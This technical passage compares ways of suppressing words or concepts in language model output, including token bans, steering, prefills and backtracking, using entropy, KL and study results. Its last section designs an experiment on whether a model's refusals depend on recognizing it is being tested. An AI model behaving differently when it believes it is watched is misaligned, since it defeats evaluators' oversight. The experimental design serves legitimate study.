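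An ordinary ban already gives the lowest possible KL divergence from the original distribution among distributions that exclude the banned tokens. *(G)I-DLE* (2025) proposes an alternative that it describes as minimizing KL. It argues that an ordinary ban distorts the remaining probabilities, because dividing them by a small number amplifies the differences between them. The absolute differences do grow, but the ratios stay the same.

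Entropy, by contrast, can rise or fall. The table shows three bans, including the ban on "sea" from the beach example.

| Probabilities before the ban | Banned token | Entropy before | Entropy after | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | First | 0.43 | 1.03 | 2.30 |
| 0.63, 0.28, 0.07, 0.02 | First (" sea") | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Three equal probabilities | Any one | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

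In the top row, one token had almost all the probability before the ban, and three tokens have substantial probability after it. In the bottom row, the ban removes one of three equally likely tokens.

A short formula gives the dividing line for a ban on one token. The original entropy consists of the uncertainty about whether the banned token comes next and the uncertainty about which other token comes if it does not:

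H(p) = h(m) + (1 − m) H(q), where h(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m)

Banning a token with probability m raises entropy only if H(q), the entropy of the remaining tokens after renormalization, is greater than h(m) / m, where h is the binary entropy function. For a token with probability 0.90, this threshold is 0.36 nats, which is less than the entropy of a fair coin toss (0.69 nats). The threshold rises to 1.39 nats at a probability of 0.50 and 3.97 nats at 0.05, equivalent to the entropy of 4 and about 53 equally likely tokens, respectively. Banning a high-probability token therefore usually raises entropy, whereas banning an unlikely one usually lowers it slightly.

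A soft ban can raise entropy more than a hard one. In the top row, entropy is 1.15 nats with a logit bias of −2 and 1.19 with a bias of −5, but only 1.03 with the hard ban. The KL divergence increases with the strength of the ban, from 0.41 to 1.96 to 2.30, so it better measures how strongly an intervention overrides the model.

### Costs over a whole reply

The expected KL over a whole reply is the sum of the expected KL at each step. In the earlier example, where "sea" has a probability of 0.05 at 50 independent places, banning it gives a KL of 50 × 0.051, or about 2.6 nats. Without the ban, 7.7% of replies would avoid the word, and −ln 0.077 is also about 2.6. In this simple case, the ban gives the same distribution as the exact method of discarding whole replies that contain "sea".

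Blocking tokens step by step does not generally produce the same output distribution as discarding whole replies that contain the concept. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the two methods match only if every allowed token is equally likely to lead to an acceptable reply. Suppose the next word could be "village", after which 90% of replies would avoid the sea, or "harbor", after which 30% would. Discarding whole replies makes "harbor" three times less likely relative to "village". A token ban keeps their original ratio, so the model more often reaches a sentence where "sea" is the obvious next word and the ban has to override it. The paper also proves that the KL divergence between the two methods at a single step is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest chances of an acceptable reply, which here is ln 3, or 1.1 nats.

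Direct measurements of entropy under constraints are rare. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) restricted a model's recommendations to a list of software services and found that entropy fell. This is weak evidence about word bans, because a list of allowed names often leaves only one possible next token, which makes the entropy zero. The paper also appears to calculate entropy after removing the forbidden tokens, in which case part of the fall would come from the calculation itself.

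Format constraints tend to remove far more probability than word bans. In a small example in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the tokens the format allowed never had more than 53% of the probability and had almost none at the start of the reply.

No published study seems to report output entropy under a ban on a concept. Yu and colleagues did not report it for their ban on reflection words.

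### How a model responds to text it did not write

The best evidence about later steps comes from G. and Lindsey, who compared a model's entropy on text it had written itself (on-policy text) with its entropy on other text. Their abstract reports that entropy was three to four times lower on the model's own text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median entropy was 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages. Web pages also differ from chat replies in style and formatting, so authorship cannot explain that whole gap.

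In a fairer comparison, five models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers as if they were its own replies. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Across comparisons of this kind, entropy on a model's own answers was lower by 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and by close to zero for models with about 2 billion, so the abstract's claim that the effect holds across size classes is too broad. The base version of Llama did not show this effect, which suggests that it comes from the instruct model's further training.

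To look for a cause, G. and Lindsey tested how one unexpected token changes the next prediction. They kept the preceding text fixed, appended a token from one of 20 ranks in the model's predictions, and measured the entropy at the next position. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

Here S is the surprise of the appended token, H is the entropy of the distribution it came from, and H′ is the entropy at the next position. When a model samples its own tokens at temperature 1, their average surprise equals H, so S − H is the excess surprise.

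The slope a was similar for the instruct model in a chat and for both the instruct and base models on web text. The constant β was strongly negative only in the chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. The chat measurements covered only the first token of the reply to each of 20 prompts, so the relation may differ later in a reply.

The researchers then tested whether activations that track surprise cause this change. They grouped activations by how surprising the latest token was, averaged each group, and steered the model toward each average. Output entropy rose when they steered toward high surprise and fell when they steered toward low surprise.

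Steering toward averages grouped by entropy instead had almost no effect. Output entropy in chats changed by only 0.04 across targets from 0 to 0.93 nats. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so they are not exactly comparable, but the result for surprise is direct evidence of a causal link.

### What this implies for bans

G. and Lindsey did not test bans, but a ban probably has a similar effect. It changes the logits after the model computes them, so the model's original prediction still favors the blocked token, and the replacement counts as surprising.

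If a model assigns four possible tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy H is 0.43 nats. The most likely token has a surprise S of 0.11 nats and a relative excess surprise, (S − H) / H, of −0.75. If a ban on that token forces the second most likely one, the surprise is 3.00 nats and the relative excess is 6.0. The average surprise of a token drawn under the ban is H(q) − ln(1 − m), where m is the banned probability and q is the distribution rescaled over the remaining tokens. Here the ban raises the average from 0.43 to 3.33 nats. If the straight-line relation holds for forced tokens, entropy at the next step should rise.

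It is unclear how long the rise would last. In low-temperature samples from the base Llama model, entropy fell as predictable tokens accumulated. A single forced word may therefore affect entropy less as the reply goes on, while a ban that blocks a word in every sentence could keep entropy high.

Cetoli (2026) ran the closest direct test in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" before the model continued. Nineteen open models each answered 100 questions with 101 different replacements. In all 19, average entropy over the eight tokens after a replacement was higher than in an ordinary answer. The increase ranged from 0.16 nats for a Gemma 4 model to 0.92 nats for gpt-oss-20b.

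A ban would probably have a much smaller effect. The software replaced every "the" with "scarf", which is far more surprising than a model's second choice. Between 62% and 97% of the answers, depending on the model, became incoherent or repetitive, or kept returning to the odd word.

The baseline was also imprecise because Cetoli compared the eight tokens with the average for a whole clean answer. The word after "the" is usually a noun or adjective, which may be harder to predict than most words, so entropy at those positions could be above average even without a replacement. Cetoli also calculated entropy from only the 20 most likely tokens.

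### Entropy after a prefill on another subject

A prefill can also raise entropy if it conflicts with what the model was about to write. G. and Lindsey tested this with their eight pairs of prompts. They placed an opening such as "Haggis is" after the specific prompt it came from and after the matching open prompt ("Think of a food"). They sampled ten replies for each combination and averaged the entropy over tokens 6 to 300.

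In the instruct model, entropy was higher after the open prompt in all eight domains. One sentence in the body of the paper states the opposite, but this appears to be a mistake, since the abstract and the plotted results both show higher entropy. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open prompt. The researchers suggest that the base model's output had not settled on a topic, so the prefill narrowed the options.

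The reversal makes it less likely that open prompts raise entropy in every model. However, the experiment had no condition without a prefill, so it does not show how much entropy rises compared with letting the model choose its own opening.

An opening about dunes could have the same effect on a model that would otherwise have started with the sea. G. and Lindsey warn that a model's behavior after a prefill differs from its natural behavior, which matters for evaluations that use prefills.

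### Steering strength

Steering also changes entropy directly, and the direction of the change depends on the strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived how token probabilities change when the steering vector is a difference of averages. Their simplified model assumes that each token belongs to one concept and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Steering with strength α then gives

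p_α(z) = p(z) exp(α M(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(α M(z′))

In this simplified model, steering is the same as adding a logit bias of α M(z) to every token z. M(z) is the average log probability of z after texts with the concept, minus the average after texts without the concept. A negative α suppresses the concept.

The table repeats the earlier example of steering away from the sea, with other steering strengths. It uses the same invented M values: 1.5 for "sea", 1.0 for "water", 0 for "rocks" and −1.0 for "road".

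| α | " sea" | " water" | " rocks" | " road" | Entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1.32 | 0.29 |
| −2 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 1.67 |
| −4 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 3.59 |
| −8 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 3.95 |

Entropy rises at first because steering lowers the probability of the word that was originally most likely. It then drops sharply as "road" gains most of the probability. Somewhere between steering strengths of −2 and −4, it falls back to 0.91, the unmodified model's entropy, so a steered model can have the same entropy as the unmodified one and still produce very different words.

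The probability of "rocks" rises to a single peak and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that all tokens follow this pattern except those with the highest and lowest M. As suppression gets stronger, the exponential factor grows fastest for the tokens with the lowest M, so their combined probability approaches 1.

Similar patterns appeared in eleven real models, although less reliably with steering at early layers. At strong negative settings, none of the tokens that became most likely was related to the suppressed concept.

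In a real model, normalization keeps the logits from growing without limit. As the strength increases, the steering vector outweighs the rest of the activations, and the logits approach fixed values that depend only on the vector. The same few tokens then get most of the probability, whatever the prompt. A tester can check for this by comparing the next-token probabilities for two unrelated prompts.

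Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not report output entropy. They measured cross-entropy, the average surprise of a fixed text according to the steered model. For small strengths, their theory predicts an increase of

½ α² × (average variance of M)

Doubling a small strength should therefore quadruple the increase in cross-entropy. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy did form a U shape around zero strength, then leveled off at high strengths.

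They conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. In their theory, this follows largely from assuming perfect training, since no change can improve a model that already predicts its training data as well as possible. The measurements on real models are better evidence, but they test how well the models predict web text and do not show that a lightly steered reply is noticeably worse.

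One suggested way to choose the suppression strength has two steps. First, the tester finds the strength at which the output degenerates, for example because a few tokens take nearly all the probability, and rules out anything stronger. Then, among the remaining strengths that keep the rise in cross-entropy below a set limit, the tester picks the one that best suppresses the concept.

### Entropy, perplexity and lexical diversity

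These three measures can move in different directions because each describes something different.

| Measure | What it describes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | How spread out the predictions are at each step | Probabilities of all tokens |
| Perplexity | How predictable a given text is to a chosen model | Probability of each token in the text |
| Lexical diversity | How varied the words in a text are | The text alone |

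*ARES* (2025) points out that entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token sampled from it. The same word can therefore be sampled from a high-entropy distribution in one sentence and a low-entropy one in another. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) likewise distinguishes the entropy of a model's predictions from the entropy of the tokens it produces, which depends on how often each token appears in the output.

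Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability of the tokens in a text, so it depends on which model scores the text. Herbster and colleagues scored steered replies with the unsteered model to measure how probable the replies were without steering. Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rose when they applied the fixed honesty vector at higher strengths.

The ban on "sea" shows that entropy can fall while perplexity rises. At that step, entropy falls from 0.91 to 0.67 nats, but the average surprise of the drawn token under the unmodified model rises from 0.91 to 1.67 nats, which raises perplexity from 2.5 to 5.3. The new distribution is more concentrated, but on words to which the unmodified model gave lower probability.

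Lexical diversity can differ from both. When a model recites a poem from memory, its output has almost no entropy, but the poem may use a wide vocabulary. If a model names every heroine Elara, its entropy at that token is low, but counting the distinct words in a single story would not reveal the repetition across stories.

Neither high nor low entropy is good in itself. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes text that drifts into low-entropy repetition and text that drifts into high-entropy gibberish. A tester should compare entropy with and without suppression and read some of the replies where it changed most.

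### How to log entropy

As with the other measurements, the prompts and sampling settings must match. For a token ban on an open model, the procedure is:

1. Sample several replies per prompt, with and without the ban.
2. At each step, save the logits before and after the ban changes them.
3. Calculate entropy from both sets at temperature 1, before any filter removes tokens.
4. Average the results by position, using the same number of tokens from every reply.

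As a hypothetical example, suppose the average entropy is 0.30 nats in the unmodified replies. In the replies written under the ban, it is 0.38 nats before the ban changes the logits and 0.36 nats afterward. The altered text raised entropy by 0.08 nats and the changes to the logits lowered it by 0.02, for a total increase of 0.06. An experimenter who logs only the final probabilities can calculate the total increase but not the two opposing changes.

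Other methods need small adjustments. With backtracking, the log should include only the tokens that remain in the reply. With a prefill, it should start after the inserted text. A steered run produces no unedited logits, so the tester has to feed the finished reply through the unsteered model afterward. An added instruction changes the prompt, so the measured change in entropy combines the instruction's direct effect with the effect of the altered reply.

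Averaging by position matters because entropy can change over the course of a reply. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) used four replies per prompt and the first 100 tokens of each. It averaged the entropy at each position across the replies, then added up the averages to estimate the entropy of a whole reply.

Average entropy may not show where a change occurs. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total in reasoning text. Most of the entropy came from a few tokens, mainly transition words. Banning words such as "wait" may therefore affect the positions that contribute most to the average. Reporting the median and the share of tokens above 1 nat as well would show whether a few positions account for the change.

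Even matched prompts cannot fully separate the effect of forced words from the effect of a change of subject, because a description of dunes may be harder to predict than one of the sea. Cetoli mentions a more careful design, which the benchmark did not use. At the step where the ban acts, the tester saves the text so far and continues it twice without further intervention, once from the blocked word and once from its replacement. Comparing entropy over the next eight tokens, across many such steps, shows the effect of a forced word before the two continuations diverge much.

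Commercial services allow only rough measurements of entropy. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which makes the calculated entropy slightly too low. The error may grow under a ban, because blocking a likely token moves probability to tokens missing from the list. The tester also needs to know whether the service reports probabilities from before or after the bias is applied. To find out, the tester can ban a word that is almost certain to come next. If the word still appears in the list with a high probability, the reported values come from before the ban.

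## Comparing the methods and choosing one

Most studies of suppression test one method, each on its own task, so their success rates can't be compared. The Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, because it tested an instruction, a token ban, backtracking and steering on the same 194 cards.

### How the Taboo study worked

Each card had a target word to describe and a list of forbidden words. A description followed the rules if it contained no forbidden word, no word with the same stem or dictionary form, and not the target itself. There were five conditions:

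- **No restriction.** The prompt gave only the target word.
- **Instruction.** The prompt also listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root.
- **Static mask.** Software applied the stem-based token ban to the description but not to the model's reasoning.
- **Backtracking.** Software compared the stem of each finished word with the forbidden ones and, after a match, went back to the word's first token and chose again.
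- **Steering.** A hook pushed the activations away from the forbidden words at layer 29 of Gemma's 34.

To find the steering direction, the researchers gave Gemma the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by one of the words on the card, and took the SAE feature that activated most strongly. They repeated this for each word and averaged the features' directions. Averaging weakens the method because, if five directions are roughly perpendicular, steering along their average moves the activations only a fifth as far along each one as steering along that direction alone at the same strength.

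The steered model's prompt never mentioned the forbidden words, so the study compares steering with an instruction but can't show whether steering helps a model that already has the instruction. The study also didn't test a prefill that leads away from the forbidden words. It used a prefill only to make gpt-oss-20b skip its reasoning.

### Which methods kept to the rules

The table gives the share of descriptions that followed the rules.

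| Condition | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Static mask | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

The paper also gives 56.7% for steering in one passage, a difference of two cards.

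All the failures under the static mask came from the target word, which the lists omitted, so adding it would have prevented them. Most failures under backtracking had the same cause, although two or three of the descriptions gpt-oss-20b wrote with reasoning still contained a forbidden word or a related form.

Steering failed in a different way. With steering, 31.4% of Gemma's descriptions still contained a forbidden word exactly as written on the card, down from 52.1% with no restriction. The share containing only a related form barely changed, from 12.3% to 11.9%.

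Steering may have produced more violations than the checking software counted. In the sample that people read, 44.8% of steered descriptions switched out of Italian, usually into English, French or Spanish. The software checked for Italian stems and dictionary forms, so it would probably have missed a forbidden word in English.

### Which descriptions were useful

Eight people tried to guess the target from the models' descriptions. They succeeded with 24 of the 63 descriptions written under a mask or backtracking (38.1%), 9 of the 29 written under steering (31.0%) and 15 of the 64 written under an instruction (23.4%).

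With samples this small, the ranking of the methods could be due to chance. The 95% Wilson intervals are 27% to 50%, 17% to 49% and 15% to 35%. Even the largest gap, 14.7 points between blocking and instruction, has an interval from about −1 to 31 points. The groups also differ in which model wrote the descriptions, since Gemma wrote all the steered ones but gpt-oss-20b wrote some of the blocked ones.

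The two guesser models processed many more descriptions, but their results on steering conflicted. The next table shows how often the target was among each model's ten most likely answers to Gemma's descriptions.

| Condition | Gemma guessing | gpt-oss-20b guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Instruction | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Static mask | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 17.0% | 8.8% |
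| Steering | 21.1% | 5.7% |

Candussio and colleagues emphasize Gemma's ranking. They argue that blocking words deprives the model of useful vocabulary, whereas steering leaves its associations with the target intact. But the steered descriptions contained many more forbidden words, which are on the card because they give the target away. Gemma guessed best with no restriction, when two-thirds of the descriptions broke the rules.

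A fair test would count only the descriptions that followed the rules, but the paper does not report that result. A rough estimate multiplies each method's guessing rate by its compliance rate, assuming the two are independent. By this estimate, 17% of the masked descriptions both followed the rules and were guessable, compared with 12% of the steered ones and 10% of the instructed ones, so steering no longer has an advantage over masking.

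The ranking by gpt-oss-20b is not much better evidence. Without reasoning, that model used the target word in 17.5% of its masked descriptions. When it acted as the guesser, the target was among its ten most likely answers for only 2.1% of the descriptions, so it often failed to guess a word that the description contained.

The researchers' other explanation, that blocking words leads to more precise paraphrases than an instruction does, is better supported. Gemma used the target equally often under the mask and the instruction, so leaked targets can't explain why it guessed the target more easily from its own masked descriptions. Leaked targets could explain the result for gpt-oss-20b, because its masked descriptions contained the target far more often than its instructed ones, and Gemma's guesses improved by only six points.

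Fluent text could also describe the wrong thing entirely. The researchers flagged 25 of 160 descriptions as inappropriate. For "semolina", one steered description was about a hard bump on the skin, and one written under blocking was about a salty drop of liquid, such as a tear. Both would pass a string match and a fluency rating.

### Comparisons that include prefilling

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, tested prefills on two suppression tasks. They told reasoning models either to leave a given word out of their reasoning or to avoid the first person. They then started the model's reasoning with 64 tokens that followed the rule and scored only what the model added.

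| Model | Omitted the word: instruction | With prefill | Avoided first person: instruction | With prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 29% | 27% | 2% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 32% | 9% | 71% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 7% | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69% | 79% | 84% | 86% |

The prefill was much better at suppressing the first person than the single word. A model can continue the impersonal style of its opening, but 64 tokens without a particular word do little to keep it from appearing later, and one use anywhere counted as a failure. The test used 30 questions per task, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

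The same researchers also banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token of the reasoning and let the model choose another opening. With the ban, Qwen3-32B avoided the first person 47% of the time, up from 14%, and omitted the word 42% of the time, up from 32%. OLMo avoided the first person 13% of the time, up from 2%, but omitted the word 2% of the time, down from 6%. When the prompt also included an example of compliant reasoning, Qwen avoided the first person 74% of the time, the best result in that test, so combining methods can help.

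The ban applies to a single step, but it changes the model's output distribution greatly there. With the instruction in the prompt, the two words had 99.84% of Qwen3-32B's probability, so removing them gives a KL divergence of about 6.4 nats.

Other comparisons concern reasoning models that recheck their work too often. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on math and coding problems: a prefill that ends the reasoning immediately, a ban on words such as "wait", a temporary penalty on such words after each new line of thought, and steering. But it measures accuracy and length, which do not show how completely a method stopped the excessive rechecking.

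The mechanism of the prefill in that comparison also would not carry over to a topic. A version printed in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) opens the reasoning with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and then inserts the marker that closes it, but models have no such marker for closing a topic.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B away from rechecking its work by adding one fixed direction at paragraph breaks. Replies to grade-school math problems became 45.8% shorter, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points across the four model sizes tested, probably because more of the checks were needed.

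Here too, the model switched languages, changing to Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems under full-strength steering. Vitenko also describes a case in which banning English doubt words led the model to do its checking in Chinese. These findings and the Taboo results are good reason to run a language detector on every reply generated under suppression.

### The methods side by side

The table combines these comparisons with the evidence on each method alone. "No evidence" means no study described here measured the effect directly while suppressing a concept.

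| | Instruction | Hard token ban | Backtracking | Prefill | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Prompt | Logit bias setting or own code | Token probabilities and continuation of partial replies | Opening of the reply | Open weights |
| What is certain | Nothing | Banned tokens never appear | Listed phrases never remain, if replacement is forced | Only the supplied text | Nothing |
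| Typical leak | The word itself, where the model is most confident of it | Synonyms, other spellings, other languages | Synonyms, other languages | Return to the subject later on | The word itself, other languages |
| Over-suppression | No evidence | Words that share a token or stem | Low for explicit requests under a soft ban | No evidence | Unrelated knowledge and reasoning |
| Speed | Almost no cost, by calculation | Almost no cost, by calculation | 69% to 96% slower at worst | No evidence | No measurable cost |
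| Refusals | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Changed in both directions |
| Output entropy | No evidence | Known at the blocked step; no evidence for later steps | No evidence | Higher after an opening on another subject | No evidence; theory predicts a rise, then a fall |

The choice of method often depends mainly on what access to the model is available. Van Deventer and colleagues could prefill GLM-5.2's replies through its commercial interface but could not ban a token from the start of a reply. They tried discarding replies that began with the unwanted token instead, but this was far too inefficient.

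### A company name that must never appear

Suppose a company wants its assistant never to write the name of a rival, the fictional firm Brightwater. The company first has to decide whether a description such as "the other big filter maker" is acceptable. If it is, the task is only to block certain strings of characters, and software can do that completely.

1. List every written form of the name, including abbreviations, web addresses, spaced versions such as "Bright Water" and spellings in other alphabets.
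2. Remove the name from the documents, search results and earlier messages that the model reads. For an unreleased product this may be nearly enough, since a model is unlikely to produce a secret name that it has never read.
3. Tell the model to discuss only the company's own products, and leave the rival's name out of the instruction.
4. On an open model, add backtracking with a hard ban on the whole name, and turn on forced backtracking.
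5. Search each finished reply for every form on the list before anyone sees it, and generate a new reply after a match.

A token ban suits this task only if the name has a token of its own. "Brightwater" probably splits into two ordinary words, and banning their tokens would block those words elsewhere too. Building the ban list automatically can block even more unrelated words. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) bans every token in the vocabulary that contains one of its keywords. One keyword is "any", which is also part of "many" and "company".

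The final search makes it possible to guarantee that the name never appears in the output, and it works with closed models too. If the service shows text as the model writes it, the software has to hold back at least as many characters as the longest form of the name.

The system has failed if a single match reaches a user. Testers should try to provoke one by asking who the company's competitors are, asking the model to spell the name letter by letter, and asking in other languages. The final search is still necessary if the tests find nothing, because after 0 matches in 1,000 test replies, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 0.38%, or about 380 replies a day for a service that sends 100,000 a day.

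The tests are more useful for measuring how often the search rejects a reply. If it rejects more than a few percent, one of the earlier steps needs improvement. When several attempts in a row contain the name, the system falls back on a fixed message written by a person, because deleting only the name would leave an obvious gap in the sentence.

### A worn phrase that should become rare

A phrase such as "a testament to" does no harm if it appears occasionally, and banning it defeats the purpose if the ban makes the writing worse. The first step is to count the phrase in perhaps 1,000 replies from the unmodified model and decide how rare it should become.

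If only a closed model is available, the user can ask it for plain wording, then ask it to rewrite each sentence that still contains the unwanted phrase. On an open model, backtracking with a soft ban is better, and the strength of 0.4 that Paech and colleagues tested is a reasonable starting point.

Removing the phrase from example texts in the prompt and from earlier replies also helps. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that inserting a single "wait" into a model's reasoning made the word about 100 times as likely at later positions. If stock phrases behave the same way, blocking the first occurrence prevents some later ones.

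Another kind of soft ban depends on the word's probability. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocks "wait" only where its probability is below a threshold. Thresholds up to 0.3 mostly removed checks that would have confirmed what the model had already found. This rule is less promising for stock phrases, because "a testament to" may be most probable in the sentences where readers are tired of it.

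Counting the banned phrase alone can't show whether the writing has improved. The check should include its likely replacements, as in this example with invented counts from 1,000 stories:

| Phrase | Unmodified | Soft ban |
|---|---|---|
| "a testament to" | 180 | 12 |
| "a tribute to" | 9 | 95 |
| "a reminder of" | 20 | 60 |
| All three | 209 | 167 |

The banned phrase appeared 93% less often, but its group as a whole appeared only 20% less often, so two other phrases have mostly replaced it. Software can find such replacements by listing the three-word sequences whose frequency rose most. A few readers should also compare stories from both versions without knowing which is which, because a lower count is no improvement if they prefer the original.

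If the model starts overusing other words or phrases, the user can add them to the list and test again. If this takes more than two or three rounds, the user can fall back on training the model with FTPO or rewriting the affected sentences after generation.

### A topic to remove for a research test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model refuses harmful requests partly because it recognizes that it is being tested. A word ban would remove the model's remarks about being tested, but the model might still recognize the test. An instruction such as "this is not a test" would introduce the idea of a test into the prompt. A prefill would change the opening of the reply, which by itself strongly affects whether the model refuses. Steering is the remaining option, although it has side effects.

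1. Record how often the unmodified model remarks on a test, how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests, and how well it answers unrelated questions.
2. Write a second version of each prompt without the signs of a test. This gives an estimate of the effect that does not depend on altering the model.
3. Find the direction using texts that are not part of the experiment, and steer only some layers. In pilot runs for *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, steering all 64 layers of the model produced incoherent text.
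4. On separate prompts, choose the lowest strength that removes the remarks. Fix it before looking at refusals, so that the choice can't favor one answer.
5. Run the experiment with this direction and with several random directions at the same strength.

The experiment has failed if refusals change more than the concept does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* reports such a case on a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. Steering away from evaluation awareness lowered the refusal rate from 31.0% to 23.1%, but lowered the rate of remarks about being tested only from 14.0% to 11.0%.

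Even if every remark that disappeared had been causing a refusal, their loss would explain only 3 of the 7.9 points. The rest could come from recognition that the model never put into words, or from damage to refusal itself. Changing individual neurons removed far more of the remarks at a similar refusal rate, so steering was not the best tool available.

The other sign of failure is a change in replies unrelated to the concept. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some combinations of layer and strength, and a string match would count those as successes.

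Milder damage is harder to see. In *ReflCtrl* (2025), steering against rechecking cut the tokens two models used to recheck their work by 75% to 85%, but it also cut the rest of their reasoning by 34% to 44%. A researcher who measured only the rechecking would have missed the second reduction.

If the random directions change refusals about as much as the real one, or if steering also reduces refusals on the prompts without signs of a test, the researcher should discard the steering result and instead compare the two versions of the prompts on the unmodified model. This comparison measures only how much the visible signs of a test change refusals, but it does not affect the model's other abilities.
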